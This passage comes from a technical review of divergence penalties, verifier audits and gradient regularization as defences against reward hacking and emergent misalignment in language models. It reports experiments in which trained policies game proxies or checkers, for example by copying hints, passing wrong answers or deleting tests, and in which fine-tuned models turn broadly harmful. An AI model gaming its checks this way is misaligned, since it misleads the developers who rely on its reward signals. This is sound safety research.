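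They also prove that penalizing the average divergence between action probabilities cannot guarantee that a policy does at least as well as the reference. This holds for KL and many other divergences, however the trainer scales them. In their counterexample, the agent can slip from a good state into a bad one that it can never leave, and the proxy reward is higher in the bad one. With γ = 0.999, the reference slips with probability 0.1 percent at each step and the learner with probability 0.2 percent. The learner diverges by less than 0.0004 nats per step, but the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from a half to two-thirds. As slips become rarer and the horizon longer, the divergence can approach zero while the harm stays as large.

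For a chatbot that writes one reply, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the KL divergence summed over tokens, with the same discounting, because each partial text can arise from only one sequence of tokens. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ once language models act over many turns or use tools. Even then, they differ only if the developer describes the state more coarsely than the full transcript, for instance by the condition of the server. The developer then has to decide which features of the world to include.

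### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track what they want under the behaviour they have in mind. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true utility is r, where r is above zero, over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Under this definition, the two can differ by any amount on pairs that the reference policy rarely or never visits.

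In one traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true utility is shorter commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. But a policy trained on speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic run freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing a correlated proxy and ending up with lower true utility than the reference policy. This definition is narrow because it excludes policies that exploit errors in the proxy but still beat the reference.

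Let u be the rise in average proxy reward over the reference, and v the rise in average true utility. Measure each in standard deviations of the per-step reward under the reference policy. Their bound is

v ≥ (1/r) · [ u − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures,

χ² = E[ μ_π(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) − 1 ],

averaged over the pairs that the learner visits. It equals exp(D₂) − 1, where D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2.

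To prove the bound, rescale the proxy and the true utility to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtract r times the true utility from the proxy. The difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under the learner is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). That average equals u − r · v, and rearranging gives the bound.

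To raise the bound, training maximizes the average proxy reward minus λ · √χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. A proxy that tracks the true utility more closely therefore needs a weaker penalty. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the bound guarantees an improvement once the proxy has risen by more than 0.6 standard deviations. For learner A, χ² is about 250, so the proxy would have to rise by about 9.5 standard deviations.

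The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the state-action pairs the reference visits, since χ² is otherwise infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for any r below 1, there are environments where a policy improves both the proxy and the true utility but no policy makes the bound positive. In those environments, the penalty prevents reward hacking by keeping the learner at the reference.

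A developer must also know r, which depends on the hidden true utility. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference's behaviour is at most 10 percent of the variance of the true utility, r is at least 0.9. But a measured r can be far too high if the test misses rare disasters. Suppose the true utility normally varies with a standard deviation of 1, but one step in a million lowers utility by a million. The overall standard deviation is then about 1,000. A proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 with the ordinary variation and ignores the disasters has a true r of about 0.0009. A test on 100,000 steps has a 90 percent chance of containing no disaster, in which case the measured r would be about 0.9.

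### The 2024 experiments

A policy's action probabilities don't directly give its occupancy measure, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the ratio μ_π/μ₀ with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the reference's. Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), needs new episodes from both policies in each round of training. A developer using it on a live system would have to keep the vetted checkpoint running on part of the traffic or in a simulation of the system.

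They tested the method on the traffic and insulin tasks and three others:

- a pandemic simulator, in which the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions
- a gridworld, in which a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes seem to be watered
- a language model trained on the scores of a small reward model, with a larger reward model supplying the true utility

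The table gives the median true utility (higher is better) over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Both occupancy columns count state-action pairs.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
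| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far below the reference. The KL penalty on actions prevented this everywhere, but it brought no real improvement over the reference in the pandemic and insulin tasks. For insulin, most of the gain came from switching to occupancy measures, and the choice of divergence mattered little. The tomato task needed both the switch to occupancy measures and a different divergence. For the language model, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

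These 2024 results are good evidence that penalizing divergence in occupancy can protect against hacks that a penalty on divergence in actions either misses or prevents only by stopping learning. They are weaker evidence that developers could tune the penalty, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weight using the true utility, which a developer does not have. However, the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights than the action penalties.

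### Heavy tails and worst cases

Kwa and colleagues argue that KL divergence is still weak against heavy-tailed rewards when it compares occupancy measures. This objection applies less to chi-squared divergence, which, like Rényi divergence, heavily penalizes large density ratios. But the chi-squared bound requires the proxy reward to have a finite variance, whereas a cap on the density ratio requires only a finite average.

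Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticize ORPO for its weak guarantee in the worst case. They assume that the true utility could be any function with correlation r to the proxy, and they train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. Solving for that function gives a different objective:

r · u − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − u²).

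This is a tighter bound on v. With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the largest possible proxy gain, u = 1, it guarantees an improvement of 0.8 standard deviations, where the earlier bound guarantees 0.5. Both bounds are positive for the same policies, those with u above √((1 − r²) · χ²), so the new objective ranks the safe policies differently but does not prove any additional policy safe. Liu, Sun and Zheng report better worst-case results than ORPO in five environments, and more stable results as the correlation varied. They also note that the true utility of pairs the reference never visits could be arbitrarily low, because the correlation does not constrain it.

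### Whether any penalty weight works

These methods all assume that some penalty weight will deter reward hacking while allowing the improvement the designers want. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this assumption in four gridworlds:

- Box Moving, in which the agent should push a box upward but can collect a spurious bonus of 5 at the bottom
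- Absent Supervisor, in which a forbidden shortcut costs the agent reward only when a supervisor is present
- Tomato Watering, in which a bucket makes all the tomatoes appear watered
- Rocks and Diamonds, in which diamonds earn 1 and rocks lose 1, but a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to 10

For each game, Opryshko and colleagues trained three agents. The frozen agent, which served as the reference, learned in a safe version of the game without the hack and then stopped learning. The hacking agent learned from the observed reward in the full game, and the intended agent learned from the true utility. The researchers scored each agent by its observed reward minus λ times the divergence of its occupancy measure from the frozen agent's, and asked whether any positive λ gave the intended agent the highest score.

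Write J for an agent's observed reward and D for its divergence. The intended agent beats the frozen one only if

λ < (J_intended − J_frozen) / D_intended,

and, when the hacking agent is further from the reference than the intended one, it beats the hacking agent only if

λ > (J_hacking − J_intended) / (D_hacking − D_intended).

Suppose the frozen agent earns a reward of 10, the intended agent earns 12 at a KL divergence of 1 from the reference, and the hacking agent earns 40 at a divergence of 5. For the intended agent to score highest after the KL penalty, the penalty weight must be below 2 to beat the frozen agent and above 7 to beat the hacking agent, so no weight works. If the hacking agent earned only 15, any weight between 0.75 and 2 would work. If the hacking agent is closer to the reference than the intended agent and earns more observed reward, no weight can work.

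Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test with 10 random seeds, two divergences and two ways of turning an agent's learned values into action probabilities. The softmax policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The epsilon-greedy policy takes the highest-valued action, except that 5 percent of the time it picks one at random. The table shows the share of seeds for which at least one weight worked.

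| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds no weight ever worked, which is unsurprising because the hack makes each rock worth ten diamonds. When a game scores 0 percent, a finer search over λ cannot help, and the developer has to change the reward, the reference or the method. A score of 40 percent means that some weight worked in four training runs out of ten, possibly a different weight in each. A developer who found a good weight in one run could not be sure it would work in the next.

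Replacing the penalty with a hard budget does not help. In the example where no weight works, a budget of 1 nat rules out the hacking agent and allows the intended one, but it also allows a policy that hacks in one episode out of five and otherwise copies the frozen agent. KL divergence is convex, so this policy diverges by at most 1 nat, and it earns 16, while the intended agent earns 12. Whenever the test fails, either a mixture of this kind or the hacking agent itself earns at least as much as the intended agent within the same budget.

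The test compares three fixed policies without training any with the penalty. Training might reach a fourth policy that improves on the reference without matching the intended agent, a result closer to what Laidlaw and colleagues aimed for. If the test fails, then, the penalty cannot select the full improvement, but it may still allow a partial one.

Opryshko and colleagues also proposed a competing method of their own. For each suspicious new experience, their agent simulates further training with and without it, scores both resulting policies by its current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. The method came close to the intended agent in all four games. It needs no safe reference policy, but it does need initial data free of hacking, and it would not reject a hack that the agent's current estimate of reward already scores highly.

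### How good the reference already is

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, observe that KL penalties on language models can produce a strong policy given a "sufficiently performant reference policy". They base this on their reading of earlier work rather than on their own experiments, which cover tasks that lack a reference policy this good. Their method uses the reference policy for comparison instead of penalizing divergence from it. People compare episodes from the reference policy with episodes from the policy trained on the proxy reward, and the method learns a correction to the proxy from their choices.

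If the reference policy's true utility is within some distance of the best achievable, any policy for which the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is zero or higher is within that distance too. But when the reference is poor, a policy can meet this condition and still be poor.

A better reference also makes it easier to find a penalty weight that works, at least with KL divergence. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so a change a tenth as large gains about a tenth as much reward with about a hundredth of the divergence. Suppose the frozen agent in the example already earned 11.8, and the intended agent was 0.01 nats away. If the hack still earned 40 at 5 nats, any weight between about 5.6 and 20 would work. √χ² does not offer this advantage, because it grows in direct proportion to a small change.

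If a model keeps learning after release, a KL penalty weight that works at first may stop working. As users bring new tasks, the best behaviour moves further from the vetted checkpoint, so the highest weight that still permits improvement tends to fall. The weight needed to deter an existing hack may not fall with it. The developer can restore the margin between the two weights by adopting a better checkpoint as the reference, but only after reviewing it as thoroughly as the first.

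## KL penalties when an automatic checker makes mistakes

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic verifier gives each response a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such verifiers, covers test suites, answer checkers, and language models that judge a response against a reference answer.

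When a checker gives only two possible rewards, the reward distribution has no heavy tail, so a policy very close to the reference cannot get an enormous average reward. The reward error is 1 for a wrong answer that passes, −1 for a right answer that fails, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a test suite has no test with an empty list, a program that crashes only on empty lists gets the same reward as a correct one.

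These errors matter more when the policy can learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the verdicts during training. When the verifier failed 5 percent of correct answers, raising the share of wrong answers it passed from 5 to 50 percent lowered the best unit-test score only from 0.892 to 0.878. With both error rates at 50 percent, a pass carries no information about correctness, yet the best score was still 0.781. Much of the score therefore came from something other than the verdicts, probably the model's existing ability, so the runs may overstate how well training tolerates errors. They also used a single random seed.

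### What the penalty bounds

Moya and colleagues study systematic errors, and they call a wrong answer that passes a hack. They work out what a KL penalty does to the probability of a hack when training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient of the penalized objective. Under those conditions the objective never falls. If p is the pass rate and K is the KL divergence from the reference, then

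p(now) − β · K ≥ p(start),

and therefore

K ≤ (p(now) − p(start)) / β ≤ (1 − p(start)) / β.

By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a hack can then differ from its value under the reference by at most √(K/2).

This limit is loose for any penalty weak enough to permit much learning. If the reference passes 70 percent of the time, β = 0.3 keeps K below 1 nat, and the limit allows the probability of a hack to change by up to 71 percentage points. With β = 0.1, the limit exceeds 100 points. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 points requires β = 15, and the best policy for that β passes only about 71 percent of the time. For hacks that the reference rarely produces, the earlier bound on single events is tighter.

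The limit applies equally to increases and decreases, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that hacks become less common or that correct answers stay at least as common. Hacks stay rare only if they were rare under the reference policy and K is small.

### Why the reward and the reference cannot identify the hacks

Suppose a coding assistant has to write a function that rounds prices. Some of its programs round half a cent up and others round it to the nearest even cent, but all of them pass because no test includes a price with exactly half a cent. Whichever rule the shop's accounts require, the programs that use the other one are hacks.

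Training is identical in the two cases. The prompts, sampled programs and rewards are the same, and the KL penalty's only other inputs are the probabilities under the trained policy and the reference policy, which are also the same. So an update that makes hacks rarer in one case makes correct programs rarer in the other. This is the reasoning behind Moya and colleagues' impossibility result, mentioned earlier, for corrections based only on the training record.

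The same comparison shows a limit of monitoring. A monitor that reads the whole training record raises an alarm just as often when every passing answer is correct as when some are hacks. If it classifies a particular passing answer as correct or incorrect, it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of these cases. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help.

These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every definition of correctness. Moya and colleagues note that a method can still succeed on a particular task, and that knowing what the task requires can remove the ambiguity. A vetted reference can supply this knowledge. If testers have read the reference policy's rounding programs and found that 99 percent are right, a developer knows that staying close to that policy favours correct answers. But this knowledge comes from the testers and covers only the kinds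 of task they examined.

### How hacks take over without a penalty

Ordinary training does not treat two equally rewarded answers equally. If every answer to a prompt has its own adjustable score, the log odds between two passing answers a and b change at a rate proportional to

(π(a) − π(b)) · (1 − V),

where V is the pass rate on that prompt. The more common answer gains on the other until nearly everything passes. In a real model the prompts share weights, so updates from other prompts also affect which answer wins.

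Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each one with two others, so the correct output had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. The prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits but an error in the first ten, so copying it was a hack that passed the check with a wrong answer. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failing answers. It then gave correct answers 30.5 percent of the time and hacks 39.1 percent of the time.

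After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4 percent of the model's answers passed the checker but only 2.2 percent were correct, averaged over five runs. Judged by the reward curve, training would have looked successful. Because β was zero throughout, the experiment does not test the KL penalty.

### The reference's own mix of right and wrong answers

The closed form from the start of the report predicts that a KL penalty would have kept the ratio of hacks to correct answers the same as under the reference, whatever the value of β. Both have r = 1, so both are multiplied by the same factor, exp(r/β). The penalized optimum lowers the probability of failing answers but doesn't change the relative proportions of passing ones.

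If the digit-replacement model had reached that optimum, about 44 percent of its passing answers would have been correct, assuming a similar ratio on every prompt. That is much better than 2.2 percent, but most of its passing answers would still have been wrong.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested the prediction in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. Their prompts were the 64 multiplications of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible answers were the 100 strings from "00" to "99". The policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong string. They varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of verifier errors fixed.

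The hack fraction is the share of passing answers that are wrong, averaged over prompts. It was 0.128 before reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, it fell to 0.025 when each wrong string passed on only one prompt. When one wrong string passed on every prompt, it ended at 0.160 on average, with individual runs between 0.02 and 0.56. At three times the learning rate, the hack fraction in this second case rose in all ten runs, by 0.600 on average.

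The difference comes from the shared weights. When a string fails on one prompt, training lowers its probability there, and because the same weights produce the string on other prompts, it becomes less likely on those too. A string that passes on one prompt and fails on 63 therefore tends to disappear, while a string that passes on every prompt isn't pushed down this way. When Li and colleagues gave every prompt its own copy of the network, the hack fraction no longer depended on how many prompts shared the string.

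The next experiment added a KL penalty toward the starting model in a setting where each wrong string passed the checker on one prompt. Raising the penalty's weight β from 0 to 0.3 changed the drift in the hack fraction from −0.104 to 0.000 and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, averaged over ten runs. The penalty kept the hack fraction at the starting model's level, whereas training without it had reduced the hacks.

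The closed form accounts for the lost accuracy. The hack fraction averages 0.128, so accuracy cannot exceed 0.872 at any β, even if every answer passes. At β = 0.3, a pass multiplies a response's weight by about 28, which still leaves some failing answers. Li and colleagues trained their starting model to reproduce a set of probabilities, and applying the formula to these gives an accuracy of about 0.82, very close to the measured value.

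They conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference's mixture of passing answers is better than the mixture training would otherwise reach. It should therefore help with the digit-replacement task and, at the higher learning rate, with the string that passes everywhere. It hurts when training would have removed the hacks anyway.

The reference policy's mix of correct and wrong passing answers is also likely to be worst on the prompts where the model has most to learn. On the hardest multiplication, the starting model's training target gave the correct product a probability of about 1 percent and a wrong string that the checker accepted about 4 percent. The optimal policy under the KL penalty would keep those proportions, so four out of five passing answers would be wrong. Developers who continue training after release presumably want the model to improve on tasks like this, where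 the vetted checkpoint often fails.

The overall share of hacks can be misleading. As more answers pass on hard prompts, those prompts account for more of the passing answers, and their passing answers are more often wrong. In the multiplication task, the overall share of hacks would rise by 0.057 under perfect filtering even though the share on each prompt stayed the same. A developer needs to compare the share of hacks prompt by prompt, or at least among prompts of similar difficulty.

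Li and colleagues suggest that their result may explain a disagreement about RLVR. They cite a preregistered comparison by Chuyifei Zhang suggesting that the wrong programs a trained model produces were already present in the base model. They also cite work by Khalifa and colleagues in which reinforcement learning amplified hacking after earlier fine-tuning on data with only about 1 percent hacking examples. The errors in Zhang's test suites were specific to single tasks, whereas the hack in the other study edits the test file and works on every task. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how widely the errors were shared across tasks for those models. The multiplication experiment also planted its wrong strings in advance, so it does not show how a policy discovers new hacks.

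### Gradient regularization

Both papers discuss an alternative that does without a reference policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximize

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from settling where a small change in the weights would change the reward sharply.

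The method assumes that similar answers have similar true quality, so a proxy reward that jumps between them must be wrong about at least one. For example, a language-model judge might suddenly give full marks to an answer with an odd arrangement of brackets. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this argument for continuous actions with normally distributed noise. Language models choose among discrete tokens, so the evidence that the argument applies to them is experimental.

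To estimate the penalty's effect, the trainer computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients measures the curvature of the reward. In one set of runs, the extra computation raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues compared the method with a KL penalty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In one version, a rule-based program checked the final answer. In the other, a small language model was given the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved.

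| Training method | Rule-based check, 0.5B | Rule-based check, 1.5B | Language-model judge, 0.5B | Language-model judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule-based check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one's, which fits many developers' decision to drop it in such training. With the judge, the larger model fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent without regularization, and the KL penalty prevented this collapse. Here the reference's mixture was clearly better than the one training reached. Gradient regularization did best in every column, although the larger model's results have no reported spread between runs.

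Ackermann and colleagues also kept the KL penalty but reset its reference to the current policy at regular intervals. They tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts. The gold reward model preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 78.1 percent of the time, up from 62.2 percent without resets. In theory, as shown earlier, such resets only weaken the penalty toward the original reference, but no fixed β matched their results. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to continued training after the reward had stopped rising, when the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's outputs.

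Gradient regularization does not limit total drift, because it lets the policy move any distance from the vetted checkpoint as long as it ends in a flat region of the objective. A developer could combine it with a KL penalty toward a fixed reference.

Gradient regularization also fails when a wrong answer lies in a flat region of the reward, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. Moya and colleagues describe the extreme case, a verifier that passes everything. The reward is then the same for every policy, so the gradient is zero and the method does nothing, even if most answers are wrong. In one of their small simulated decision tasks, the probability of hacks rose despite gradient regularization. Deleting a failing test may be another flat case, since it works however the model words the command.

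Moya and colleagues' impossibility result applies to this method too. It is consistent with the theorem about flatness because that theorem also assumes that true quality changes smoothly. Whether that assumption holds depends on the task. In mathematics, for example, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

### Checking the checker

Developers can get the missing information through an audit, in which a person or system more reliable than the verifier checks a sample of passing answers. Moya and colleagues use the hacks found this way to estimate which change in the weights would make hacks more common, and they subtract that change from each update. They first remove the part of it that would affect the pass rate, so that the correction replaces hacks with correct answers without slowing the rise in reward.

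On the digit-replacement task, auditing every passing answer took about 293 audits per run and raised correctness from 30.5 to 97.2 percent. Auditing a quarter of them took 72 audits and raised correctness to 95.2 percent. A simpler correction that skipped the removal step ended slightly higher, at 98.4 percent with full auditing and 96.1 percent with a quarter audited, but improved more slowly early in training.

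Audits can also show which verifier errors to fix. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors, so an error count would not have distinguished them. Accuracy was 0.987 after removing the wrong string that the verifier accepted on every prompt, and 0.909 after removing the strings that it accepted on only one prompt each. At three times the learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

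Developers may be able to anticipate some failures before a full training run. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built exact verifiers and degraded them in seven ways, such as checking only the outcome or using a language-model judge. They trained against each degraded version while the exact one scored every response. They report that an audit of the verifier and a short pilot run together predicted which kind of failure would follow.

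The digit-replacement task made auditing easier because copying the hint was already common when training began. If a coding assistant exploits a fault in its test suite in one response out of 100,000, a developer who audits 7,200 random passing answers has only about a 7 percent chance of seeing an example.

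## KL penalties against misalignment that spreads from narrow fine-tuning

A KL penalty does not measure how an update changes a model's answers to prompts outside the training data. Those changes can be harmful. In the best-known example, emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow, flawed task begins to misbehave in unrelated conversations.

Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that misalignment can spread from narrow fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Betley's group trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer ordinary Python requests with insecure code, without warning the users. The trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The dataset had 6,000 examples, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two control datasets of the same size. One contained secure code. In the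 other, the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and models trained on it seemed to behave normally.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions chosen after the results were known, but only 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all became misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data, such as response length.

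A model that learns from live use could receive this kind of data by accident. If a coding assistant is rewarded whenever users keep its edits, and users rarely notice security holes, the feedback will favour insecure code that works.

### The defences compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty on the fine-tuning data stops the spread. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets: the insecure code, and legal, medical and security advice that was harmful in subtle ways. Each run made one pass over 5,400 examples. The loss was

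L = L_new + λ · KL,

where L_new is the usual supervised loss on the new answers, and the KL term compares the model's token probabilities with the original model's on the same training data. The comparison is cheap because they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that the trainer can switch off to recover the original model. They set λ to 0.1 and compared the penalty with four other approaches:

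- a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations, called LDIFS
- persona vectors, which add an "evil" direction to the activations during training so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant
- interleaving, which mixes ordinary safe examples into the training data

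Interleaving was tested in four versions. The first used randomly chosen safe examples. The second used examples to which deliberately misaligned models gave a much lower probability than the aligned model did. The third also left out refusals, and the fourth used answers written by the original model.

For each dataset, the table shows the percentage of misaligned answers that the 7-billion-parameter model gave after training to 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. A language model judged these answers. The last two columns are averages over the four datasets. "Narrow misalignment" is the percentage of harmful answers within the domain of the training data.

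| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| No defence | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Activation penalty (LDIFS) | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
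| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Interleaving, random (5% added) | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Interleaving, selected (5%) | 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 36.4 | 17.0 |
| Interleaving, selected, no refusals (5%) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 36.3 | 13.4 |
| Interleaving, original model's answers (20%) | 0.7 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 36.6 | 14.5 |

The KL penalty removed 90 to 92 percent of broad misalignment on every dataset and kept answers more coherent than any other defence did. Each figure comes from a single run, and a second listing of the same legal setting gives 3.0 percent instead of 2.2. On the larger model, the penalty cut broad misalignment from 41 to 6 percent on the legal data and from 41 to 3 percent on the security data.

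The KL penalty also removed almost half of the narrow misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback, because a company that sells fine-tuning wants customers' models to learn unusual tasks. It would be welcome in a brake on bad feedback, since the developer does not want the insecure code either. But the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful lessons from useful ones, so it makes anything new harder to learn.

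Changing the penalty weight λ shows how closely broad misalignment is linked to the narrow kind. On the code data, λ = 0.03 cut broad misalignment from 4.0 to 0.5 percent and left narrow misalignment at 50 percent, almost as high as without a penalty. On the legal data, the same λ left broad misalignment at 18 percent. Raising λ to 0.3 almost eliminated it, but the model then learned almost nothing from the data, giving harmful legal answers only 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 22.7 percent without a penalty.

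### The cost on harmless tasks

To measure how much each defence hinders useful learning, Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems in which the symbols change meaning. In the first altered tier, + means multiply and × means add, so 4 + 2 is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on this tier from 0 to 30 percent, and the other defences they tried on it did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. With the KL penalty, the score stayed at 0, and scores on the two harder tiers did not change either. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the penalty did no harm.

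The KL penalty did not lower the model's score on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0 before training, 41.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6 percent with the KL penalty. One likely reason for the difference from OpSwap is that the original model is confident about what 4 + 2 equals but probably has no strong competing answer to the Faroese questions. Changing a confident answer takes much more divergence than changing an uncertain one.

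Confidence may not explain the whole failure. Suppose the original model gives the answer 8 one time in a million. With λ = 0.1 and the learner first in the KL divergence, the loss is lowest when the trained model gives that answer about two-thirds of the time. One pass over the data may have been too short to reach that rate, or the software may have scaled the penalty differently from the formula. A developer therefore cannot tell how strong a penalty is from its coefficient alone.

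### Why a narrow lesson becomes a general one

Kaczér and colleagues summarize an explanation by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. The general solution takes a smaller change in the weights and is more stable. Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty can suppress the general solution, but misalignment spreads again after a little training without the penalty.

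A toy model with two weights shows how this could happen. Its tendency to give harmful answers is a + b on medical prompts and a on all other prompts, and both weights start at zero. Training on bad medical advice pushes a + b to 1. The smallest change that achieves this is a = b = 0.5, which also raises the tendency on every other prompt to 0.5. The narrow solution, a = 0 and b = 1, is a larger change, of length 1 instead of 0.71. Training finds the general solution because the tendency on medical prompts depends equally on both weights, so every update moves them equally.

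In this model, a penalty on the medical prompts limits a + b, so it reduces the spread only by reducing what the fine-tuned model learns about medicine. That matches the results on the legal data. A penalty on other prompts would limit a and leave b free, so what the fine-tuned model learns would stay narrow. If the developer later dropped the penalty while the fine-tuned model still had something to learn, further updates would raise a again.

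The fourth version of interleaving comes close to testing a penalty on other prompts. Training a model on answers sampled from the original model minimizes, on average, KL(π₀ ‖ π) on those prompts, the same KL direction Li and Hoiem used for image classifiers. When Kaczér and colleagues added 50 percent of such data to the 7-billion-parameter model's training, broad misalignment fell to between 0.4 and 0.6 percent on all four datasets, and narrow misalignment stayed as high as with no defence. This is good evidence that the choice of prompts matters at least as much as the strength of the penalty, and it supports the earlier suggestion to include a fixed set of prompts in every update.

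*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to choose those prompts. The researchers measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A developer can compute these distances before training and put more of the nearby prompts in the anchor set. When the researchers rewrote advice datasets as code and code datasets as advice, keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. They take this as evidence that misalignment spreads by similarity to the training data, and reject the common view that the model adopts an evil persona.

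### Misalignment that standard questions miss

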